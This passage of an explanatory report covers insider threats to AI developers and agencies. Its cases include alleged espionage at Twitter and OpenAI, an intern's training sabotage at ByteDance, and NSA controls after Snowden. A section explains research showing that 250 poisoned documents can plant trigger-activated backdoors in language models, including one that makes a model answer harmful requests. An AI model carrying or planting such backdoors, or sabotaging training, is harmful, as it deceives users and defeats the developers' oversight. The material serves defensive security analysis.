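Abouammo stayed in the United States and went to trial. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire fraud, two of money laundering and one of falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other wire fraud counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

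The judge sentenced Abouammo to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024, an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

A year later he won a narrower point at the US Supreme Court. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in 2018, he claimed that the Saudi money was for consulting, went upstairs, made a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them. Prosecutors tried him for this in San Francisco, where the investigation was based. In *Abouammo v. United States*, decided on 11 June 2026, the justices held unanimously that this count should have been tried in the place where he made the invoice. They reversed that conviction and returned the case to the appeals court.

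The ruling left his other convictions in place, including the one for acting as a foreign agent (Internazionale, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The justices also recounted, as background, that he had passed on confidential information about two dissidents and received $300,000. His access was narrow, yet the buyer paid him the equivalent of $150,000 per dissident, although part of the money may have been for other favours, such as helping Saudi officials get their accounts verified.

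### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. He faces an unproven charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

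Prosecutors allege the following. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before then, although he was not authorised to enter it or join meetings there. People in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's relations with governments.

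The charging document also includes a surveillance picture of a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, looking behind the television. Press captions date it to 5 October. If that date is right, he came back to check on the device five days after OpenAI had found it.

Prosecutors also claim that he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder, add live listening and encrypt the memory card (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and infant son left without him, on business-class tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had bought (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture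 in the kingdom, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the ticket "prepaid", and said that Alfozan had been proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). A job offer from a Saudi company would innocently explain some of the royal contact and perhaps the flight, but it would not explain a recorder if prosecutors can prove that he planted it.

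On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to the royal contact (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay a bond of any amount, which Tse found "problematic". On 24 November, Tse reversed his decision and granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan is to put up half the money, and three friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

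Tse said at the hearing, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would flee, not whether he was guilty. The charge concerns the recording itself, so prosecutors can win without showing who would have received it. They failed to prove a link to a foreign government in Ding's case and have not yet tried to prove one in this case. The FBI director and the director of national intelligence spoke of national security and a race for superintelligence when they announced the arrest. Those statements went well beyond the charge, and the evidence presented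 in court so far does not support them.

### Asking the company's own AI

Prosecutors say Alfozan also used an AI tool that OpenAI provides for its employees to look for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Someone considering a job in Riyadh might ask the same questions out of curiosity.

Employees at a large company can often open far more documents than they could find, so the difficulty of searching protects many of them. An AI search tool weakens that protection. An employee can ask it a question in plain language and get an answer assembled from a calendar entry, a chat message and a travel request, each of which might be harmless alone.

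The risk depends partly on whose permissions the tool uses. If it can read only what the person asking can read, it speeds up their search but doesn't give them access to any new files. If it runs under its own account with wider permissions, any employee may be able to use it to extract material they could not open directly. A tool with its own account resembles the inference server, which can read the weights on behalf of everyone who deploys code to it.

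These tools can also help defenders, because a typed question is better evidence of what someone wanted than a list of opened files. A company that keeps the questions can search them later. But the technical research was allegedly done through a wife's chatbot account, which OpenAI would have had no reason to associate with an employee.

### One shared repository and years of warnings

The arrest prompted former OpenAI employees to talk about the company's security. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

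Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which was kept in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anybody with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company and one of the five said it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

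OpenAI answered that the monorepo does not hold all its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

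The two accounts are compatible because the sources described what many people could see and OpenAI described what it keeps elsewhere. OpenAI's reply eases the concern that engineers could copy weights straight from the repository, but it does not establish whether an engineer could change shared code that later runs on a machine where the weights are loaded. That depends on who must approve the change. Separate storage also does less to protect know-how, which can leak through ordinary source code.

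In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. The recorder turned up a month later, so it cannot have prompted the move. A company in a close race would be reluctant to take so many engineers off other work, which suggests that management had come to share at least some of the staff's concerns. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The transfer is some evidence against his claim, but Reuters cited only one unnamed source for it and did not report how long it would last or what the engineers had finished.

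### Did tighter access force the switch to a microphone?

The two cases could be read as evidence that access controls blocked the easy method of spying and left a slow, risky one. At Twitter, an engineer could allegedly pull thousands of records from his desk. Eleven years later, an engineer at OpenAI, a more security-conscious company, allegedly had to build a recorder and sneak it into a room, where colleagues found it in two days.

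To support that reading, prosecutors would need to show that Alfozan tried and failed to open restricted files before he turned to the recorder. The public allegations don't describe any such attempt. The alleged searches with the AI tool are evidence against that reading, because they suggest he could look for sensitive information about executives from his desk. If the former employees are right about the monorepo, an engineer who wanted technical secrets may have been able to get them more easily there than with a recorder.

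The targets also differed. Alzabarah allegedly wanted facts in a database, and a lookup tool is the natural way to get them. Executives may never write down what they say about a negotiation or an unfinished plan, so the recorder may have been the best way to get that information, regardless of file permissions.

The cases that become public also overstate how often insiders use crude methods, because those methods are easier to notice. A colleague can stumble on a bug behind a television, but an engineer who spent the same week reading code he had permission to read would probably not be in court.

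There is better evidence of a shift within the Twitter case. Abouammo could open only a few records, and within months of his first lookups the Saudi side was cultivating a reliability engineer. The limits on Abouammo's access did not end the effort and may have redirected it towards someone with more access, although he was also about to leave and his contacts may simply have needed a replacement. For an AI company, this implies that narrowing access for most staff makes the few who keep it more valuable to recruit, so those few need the strongest controls.

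A comparison of specific controls shows how little the two alleged methods have in common.

| Control | Alzabarah's alleged lookups | Alfozan's alleged recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions the job does not need | Blocks the tool he used | Does not affect the recorder, but might hide travel plans from a search |
| Approval by a second person for each lookup | Forces him to invent a reason or find an accomplice | No effect |
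| Alerts on unusual volume | Catches the bulk searches, misses single lookups | No effect |
| Locked rooms and regular checks for devices | No effect | Keeps the recorder out, or shortens the time it runs |

Even when restrictions only change a thief's method, they can help a lot, depending on what the company is protecting. Model weights are terabytes of numbers, so a thief who is kept off the servers and has to rely on a microphone in a conference room cannot steal them. The same restrictions protect know-how much less, because an hour of executives explaining what worked and what failed could save a competitor months.

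This also explains why AI companies have begun to divide up their buildings. The turnstiles and tented spaces that the *Financial Times* reported at OpenAI in November 2026 could physically enforce rules about who may enter a room. According to the Justice Department, Alfozan was already barred from the executive conference room, but that rule did not keep the recorder out. Meta's closed building applies the principle of least privilege to physical access, since rank alone does not get anyone in.

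Cleaners, technicians and the people who work inside still have to enter, and any of them could carry a recorder. Walls also don't prevent remote access. Alzabarah allegedly kept opening users' records from Saudi Arabia, where he spent a month on approved leave in the summer of 2015.

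## ByteDance's intern case and the sabotage of training

The cases at Google, xAI, Twitter and OpenAI all concern information that someone took or allegedly tried to take. Insiders can also damage a model during training. In the best-known example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with its training runs. The intern admits that he stopped a colleague's programs, but he and his former colleagues disagree about nearly everything else. A Beijing court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) for breach of contract, and ByteDance has appealed.

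### ByteDance's account and the rumours

Tian Keyu became an intern at ByteDance in 2021, the year before he began graduate study at Peking University, and worked on image-generation models in its commercial technology team. He was a researcher, not an infrastructure engineer, but former colleagues accuse him of changing software on shared training machines. Infrastructure engineers change such software every day, often with wider permissions than researchers have.

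ByteDance described the misconduct in a notice to all staff on 5 November 2024. 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the company accused Tian of writing and altering code in June and July to attack his team's training jobs, because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. Later in November, ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. Chinese companies rarely sue interns or ask an employee for so much, according to Insurance Journal (2024). ByteDance had at first left the matter to his university. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the news site Phoenix, reports that, according to company insiders, ByteDance went to court because he kept blaming another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

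Much larger figures had already spread on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) reported that posts in October 2024 described a trainee who planted malicious code in a group of GPUs and caused up to $10 million in damage. According to DIGIT, ByteDance called a rumour of more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". It confirmed that the intern had interfered with a research project but said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that this "did not affect the formal commercial projects and online business".

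ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in October and to stress it in court a month later. Even in court, it claimed only about a ninth of the $10 million cited in the posts.

### Five stops in ten days, or five months of sabotage

Tian gave his first full account on a podcast on 12 October 2026, four days after news broke that investors had valued his new AI company at $200 million. He said another intern had taken colleagues' computing power and stopped their programs, and that managers had done nothing. Tian then got ChatGPT to write a program that stopped or stalled the other intern's jobs. He said he used it about five times in ten days, never lacked computing power himself and acted out of "simple justice", according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He had already told Bloomberg that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. He conceded this was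 wrong and called it a "vigilante act", according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

Within 13 hours of the podcast, former colleagues published a rebuttal of more than 10,000 characters, which several of them signed with their real names. They allege that the sabotage ran from March to July 2024. They say it began with LlamaGen, a research project on fewer than 100 GPUs that relied on a component Tian provided. The model did not train properly until its developers downloaded a fresh copy of that component from a public source, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

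From April, the alleged target was Goku, a video-generation project. Its runs failed every day or two at first, and later within three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the fault. According to the colleagues, Tian sat in on their meetings and changed his code in response to whatever they were checking.

On 30 July a team member happened to notice altered code in the training software on one machine. The machine's login records listed only two users, its owner and Tian. Tian told his manager that he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder.

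The colleagues also allege that the image model Tian showed them as progress on his own project was PixArt, which anyone could download. He supplied it as a packaged program, and the engineer who installed it could not see how it worked. If the allegation is true, his team spent months testing a model without anyone checking where its weights came from.

凤凰网 looked into three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. They were well placed to know what happened, but they also lost months of work and have reason to be angry. ByteDance's notice supports their account of the motive and of attacks on a research project, though it covers only June and July. Tian's changing story weakens his account. 虎嗅 reports that in 2024 a widely shared screenshot showed him blaming someone else, but on the podcast he said he had never denied what he did. Neither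 he nor ByteDance had answered the new allegations by 13 October.

The court rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian must also forfeit all his wages from the internship. Tian described the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so that sum may include the forfeited wages. A court can find a breach of contract without deciding how many training runs failed, so the ruling does not settle which account is right. The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

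Both accounts describe poor control over the cluster. Even if Tian's is entirely accurate, one intern with administrator rights could halt other people's training, and a second could halt his in return, without either needing anyone's approval.

### What restoring a checkpoint can repair

A saboteur may want to stop a training run, degrade it quietly, or plant hidden behaviour in the finished model. These goals require different access, and the chances of repairing the damage differ.

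| Aim | Access it needs | How it shows | Does restoring a checkpoint repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Control of jobs, machines or storage | At once, as a crash that may look like an ordinary fault | Usually, if the checkpoints survive and the cause is gone |
| Degrade it quietly | Ability to change code, shared software, settings or data | Slowly, as instability or disappointing results | Only from a checkpoint that predates the change, and with clean software |
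| Plant hidden behaviour | Ability to change training data or the weights | Perhaps not until someone uses the trigger | Only from a checkpoint that predates the change, and with clean data |

Crashes are so common in large runs that a deliberate one can pass unnoticed. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, according to figures from its paper cited by 虎嗅. That is about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 1,000 chips should have one about every two days.

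Goku began with roughly as many GPUs as Tian's own project, about a thousand, so its early failures were close to what Meta's rate predicts. Later, when runs were failing every two or three hours, the rate was about 20 times higher. The comparison is rough because new software has its own bugs and Goku received more GPUs over time, but a team that tracked failures per chip would still have had a reason to look for causes other than faulty hardware.

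Restoring a checkpoint would not have fixed the problem that the colleagues describe. The altered code was in software on the machines, not in the model state that a checkpoint saves, so a restarted run would have loaded it again. In LlamaGen's case, the fault was in a component that the developers had brought in from outside the run.

Quiet sabotage also costs more than a crash because it goes unnoticed for longer. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. A crash destroys at most an hour's work, worth $20,000. If someone quietly corrupts the run and engineers notice 30 days later, they must return to the last checkpoint before the change, losing 720 hours of work worth $14.4 million. If the company deletes checkpoints after a week to save space, it has to restart the run from the beginning.

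To recover, the company has to remove the saboteur's access and date the earliest change. It then rebuilds the machines from trusted software, checks the data and restarts from a checkpoint older than that change. The hardest part is dating the change. ByteDance's notice implies about two months of sabotage and the colleagues allege nearly five, so the choice of checkpoint would depend on which account the engineers believed.

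### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

Hidden behaviour usually takes the form of a backdoor, which makes a model act normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents that teach the model the unwanted response. Security researchers had assumed that this required control of a fixed percentage of the data. The largest models train on so much text that controlling even a small percentage would be impractical.

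*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish.

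They tested a harmless effect, in which the model should produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which captures how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. One hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, with perplexity rises above 200. The largest model learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the smallest, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

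In a smaller experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to answer harmful requests that included the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

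The fine-tuning experiment involved a dangerous behaviour, but the researchers added the poison during the last stage of training. When they poisoned the much larger initial data, they tested only gibberish and the switch to German, which Anthropic described as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and they consider earlier findings on that question inconclusive. They also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more documents. The steady result across model sizes is a good reason to worry about larger models, but 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of the leading companies, so the figure of 250 cannot be assumed to apply to their models.

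The study's attacker edits public web pages or infiltrates a contractor that supplies data. An engineer who maintains a company's data pipeline could have an easier task, because he may be able to add documents after the filters have run. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, or roughly two megabytes of text, which would be a tiny change to the stored data. A company that records who added each file can trace the documents once it suspects tampering, but ordinary tests don't reveal a good backdoor.

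### Destruction at Cisco, Eaton and a Beijing company

Engineers outside AI have committed blunter sabotage. Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco around April 2018. That September, he accessed the company's cloud servers without permission and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines supporting WebEx Teams, Cisco's messaging and video-meeting service. He admitted this in a plea agreement, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to two years in prison.

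Davis Lu worked as a software developer at Eaton, a power-management company, from 2007. According to US prosecutors, he began to sabotage its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. Some of his code crashed servers by overloading them. Another piece checked whether his account in the staff directory was still active, and would lock out everyone else if it was not. Eaton disabled the account in September 2019. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him that August to four years in prison.

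| | Cisco, 2018 | Eaton, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | None officially, but he could still get in five months after resigning | A developer's normal access, including a server that no other developer used |
| Damage | More than 16,000 customer accounts went down | Servers crashed, and thousands of users worldwide could not log in |
| Recovery | Up to two weeks; about $1.4 million in staff time and over $1 million in refunds | Prosecutors put losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, the defence at under $5,000 |
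| Evidence pointing to him | The code came from his own Google Cloud account | The code ran under his user name, and its lockout function contained his initials |

Cisco could have prevented the deletion by revoking all of Ramesh's access when he left, but at Eaton, revoking Lu's access triggered the damaging code he had planted while he was a trusted employee. Only a check on what he was installing could have stopped it. A company about to dismiss an engineer should therefore check which programs run under that person's account before disabling it.

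Both men were easy to trace because they used their own accounts. At ByteDance, too, login records narrowed the search to one name within a day of someone noticing the altered code. In these cases the records were enough to identify a suspect afterwards, but they did not prevent the damage. Someone who stole a colleague's password would be harder to trace.

A newer case, which the Chinese press calls Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, involves training data. A court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his company about 204,000 yuan, according to *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a report from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home). DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, an AI-generated bulletin, is more detailed but less reliable. It says that Wang logged in to a disused server cluster without authorisation in September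 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data, and that his appeal ended in June 2026. It also describes the deletion as a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with a conviction for destroying a computer system. No checkpoint can replace deleted training data, so recovery would depend on a separate backup.

Ramesh, Lu and Wang all received longer sentences than Linwei Ding did for stealing Google's trade secrets. Three cases in two countries do not establish a pattern, but destruction may be easier to punish because the victim can show a court what stopped working. Victims of quiet sabotage lack that evidence. ByteDance failed at its first attempt to win the 8 million yuan it sought from Tian, who has faced a civil suit but no prison sentence.

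### Less access than stealing weights

Stealing know-how requires only read access to documents, which is less access than any saboteur needs. Stealing weights is harder because the thief must also get terabytes of data out of the network. A saboteur doesn't have to get data out, and can choose among the many things a training run depends on, including code, shared software, data, storage and the scheduler.

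However, companies usually grant permission to change systems more sparingly than permission to read them. Requiring a second person to review every change also hinders a saboteur, but not someone copying documents. Quiet sabotage also takes skill and constant attention. If the colleagues are right, Tian had to keep revising his code for months, and the scripts he left behind became evidence against him. Crude sabotage therefore probably needs less access than stealing weights, but sabotage that stays hidden may need just as much, along with a better understanding of how training works.

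Large file sizes slow theft but not sabotage. Copying Wang's 89 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than eight days, but he could have deleted them with a short command. Egress limits do not stop poisoned documents or altered code, because these enter the training system or start inside it. If the sabotage succeeds, the company itself distributes the damaged model to its customers.

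Restricting changes is more useful. A company can require a second person's approval and keep backups that even an administrator cannot erase for a set time. But approval covers only the changes that engineers submit. Tian's former colleagues allege that he used administrator rights to replace software already installed on the machines, which would have bypassed any review of the team's code. To catch that, a company also has to compare the software running on its machines with the version it approved.

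## The NSA after Snowden: limits on system administrators

Tian Keyu's former colleagues say he used administrator rights to bypass code review at ByteDance. Edward Snowden had similar rights when he copied classified files in 2012 and 2013 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA responded by announcing tighter controls on its administrators, and outside auditors later reviewed the results. Snowden has acknowledged the leak. US prosecutors charged him with theft and espionage offences in June 2013, but he had already left the country and has never stood trial.

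### What the job let him reach

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Snowden worked at the NSA through two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. In spring 2012 he became a systems administrator in a technical support office in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. He began downloading files in bulk on 12 July.

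To keep machines running, systems administrators at the NSA, like those at an AI company, often need accounts that bypass ordinary file permissions. Snowden could reach much of what other people had stored on the systems he looked after, and his methods took no advanced skill. According to the committee, he searched colleagues' network drives and used download tools that the NSA kept for legitimate administrative work.

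Snowden's job also involved moving large amounts of data, so his copying did not set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job and continued copying.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to Booz Allen as an analyst, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had used to take files out, so he went back after hours to his old desk, a 20-minute drive away, though he had no work reason to be there. Like the leftover permission that Ali Alzabarah allegedly used at Twitter, Snowden's access to the old desk should have ended when his job changed.

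### How many files, and whose passwords

The committee puts the total at more than 1.5 million documents. General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2014 that the agency could count what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, but not what he took with him. Snowden told *Wired* the same year that the true number was far smaller than officials claimed. The official figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than 0.1 percent of that number.

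His use of colleagues' accounts is also in dispute. The committee says he misled several co-workers into giving him their credentials, and that one of them later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues. He called the committee's report a "parade of falsity", according to Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016). The committee did not interview him or the people he worked with, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them, so its evidence on this point is third-hand. If he did use their passwords, stronger login checks might have limited what he took.

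### What the agency promised

According to The Washington Times (2013), NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had access similar to Snowden's in parts of the agency's networks. He admitted that nothing had alerted the agency during the theft and promised ways to track what administrators were doing and taking, Rappler reported.

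Alexander announced more measures that summer. Under a "two-man rule", an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The NSA would also lock its server rooms and require two people to enter. A report quoted in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, a post by the security specialist Schneier, said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reported that the NSA was also considering letting fewer employees use thumb drives. In August, Alexander said the agency was cutting its administrators by about 90% and automating much of their work, The Fiscal Times reported.

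Schneier argues in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, and that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people. A 90% cut in administrators would make it cheaper to pair those who remained, but it would also leave fewer people qualified to check each other's work. Automating administrators' work also shifts some of the risk to whoever maintains the software.

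### A rule made for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule comes from the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. It forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or certain critical components. Both people must be authorised for the task, which includes passing a screening programme, and must know the correct procedure. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, and act at once to stop it.

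Spy cases and leaks led to the rule being used to protect information. The Navy applied it to encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union. The military introduced a version of the rule after Chelsea Manning, a soldier, copied hundreds of thousands of secret files onto CDs for WikiLeaks, according to The Daily Dot.

The two-person rule is harder to apply to computers than to weapons. Weapons technicians follow a written checklist in steps that a colleague can watch, whereas an administrator may type one line that starts hours of copying. Suppose an administrator asks to put 40,000 files on a portable drive because a server is being replaced. To judge the request, the approver would have to know whether that server is due for replacement, whether such moves normally involve a drive, and whose files they are. An approver who knows none of this can only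 judge whether the request sounds reasonable, so a thief could get approval by giving a plausible reason.

Even an approver who doesn't understand the request makes theft harder, because the thief has to put a lie on record and cannot act on impulse. But Snowden had already talked his way past a colleague who knew the work well enough to be suspicious and had no evident means of blocking the copying. An approver needs both the knowledge to spot a bad request and the power to refuse it. Alexander seems to have at least partly understood this. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that he told Congress the two people should have comparable authority and experience.

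It also matters where the second person stands. Snowden copied files over the network from a desk, so a rule requiring two people to enter a server room would not have stopped him. The House committee named three fairly simple changes that would have stopped him or sharply reduced what he took:

- automatic detection of misused bulk-download tools
- disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who had no need for it
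- a second person for every transfer to removable media

### What the auditors found in 2016

The public can rarely read an independent review of promises like Alexander's. In this case, Congress ordered an independent review, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The government released a censored version the following year after *The New York Times* sued for it, according to *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms* (Kahn, 2017).

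The NSA had drawn up 40 measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors chose to examine seven that they thought especially important to security. All seven concerned privileged access, meaning more access than an ordinary user needs. Between January and July 2016 they visited the agency's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They read policies and logs, interviewed staff and tried to get into server racks.

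| Measure | Finding | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Set levels of administrator access according to task | In place | The NSA finished the new model in December 2014 |
| Count administrators and remove access they did not need | In place | The NSA reported this done in August 2013 |
| Require two people in data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites, and there was no guidance on managing keys |
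| Require two proofs of identity from administrators | Partial | The check did not cover all high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose after a recount |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose after a recount |

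The NSA failed to reduce its number of privileged users after the Snowden leak. Before the leak, it did not know how many it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce when the auditors asked. In summer 2013 it took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back. It recorded the reduction as complete that July, although applications continued until September. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number of privileged users rose steadily from then on.

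Much the same happened with the staff who could move data on removable media, the route that mattered most in Snowden's case. The old list of these staff had become corrupted, and in January 2014 the NSA made everyone reapply. It received fewer requests than an earlier estimate, which it could not document, and called the difference a reduction. Approvals increased over the next 12 months.

Some of this growth may be harmless, since people who lost access they needed would have asked for it back. The figures were redacted from the published audit, so the size of the increase is not public. There is also no reliable count from before the leak, so it is impossible to tell whether the NSA had more privileged users in 2016 than in Snowden's time. The published audit also doesn't establish whether Alexander achieved his 90% cut, which applied only to administrators. An AI company that wants to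 reduce access to its weights should start with an accurate count.

The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy defining when each measure would be complete. A senior NSA technology official told them that the agency had focused more on taking action than on assessing specific risks. The agency asked them to reword that passage to stress the urgency after the leak. The auditors agreed that the situation had been urgent but kept their wording. Urgency reasonably excuses a rushed recount in 2013, but three years later it was a poor excuse for unlocked racks. Gregory Smithberger, the chief information officer, still considered the progress "a good news story" and argued that no single measure could remove every threat.

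The auditors did not choose the measures or sites at random, so the results cannot be generalized to all 40 measures or to every NSA building. Of the measures they examined, the NSA had carried out two effectively, a policy and a headcount. It was less effective at carrying out measures that required it to watch people constantly or permanently remove their access.

### Unfinished business

A second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), has most of its findings censored. In the NSA's reply, which is less censored, Michael Rogers, then the agency's director, accepted that it had lacked a prioritised strategy, had not fully carried out its plans, had weak internal controls and had failed to set up adequate physical inspections. The agency's stated goal was that no administrator could act unobserved, but the auditors still told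 it to find desktop computers where nobody was monitoring user activity.

Divided management was part of the difficulty. Until August 2016, the chief information officer set policy for all the NSA's technology but directly managed only some of it, while other directorates ran their own systems. The agency then put all its technology under one directorate and expected to finish its security improvements by mid-2018.

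The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* for April to September 2018 found that two-person access was still "not properly implemented" for data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same failing, as did ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022), more than eight years after Alexander announced the rule. These reports do not give the share of rooms that failed, so the problem could have shrunk considerably while remaining on their lists of unresolved findings. But even with money, orders from Congress and regular inspections, the NSA could not get a fairly simple rule followed everywhere. A company that announces two-party control should expect similar gaps unless software enforces the rule.

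### Leaks after the reforms

Checks on what people carried out of the building failed to stop Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, from taking classified material home for about 20 years until his arrest in August 2016. He pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) puts the amount he took at over 50 terabytes, but prosecutors had used about that figure for all the data they seized, classified or not.

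Reality Winner, a contract linguist at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a secret report on Russian hacking in May 2017 and mailed it to a news organisation. Logging worked well after the fact, showing that only six people had printed the report. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months. Least privilege failed because she could open and print a document unrelated to her job.

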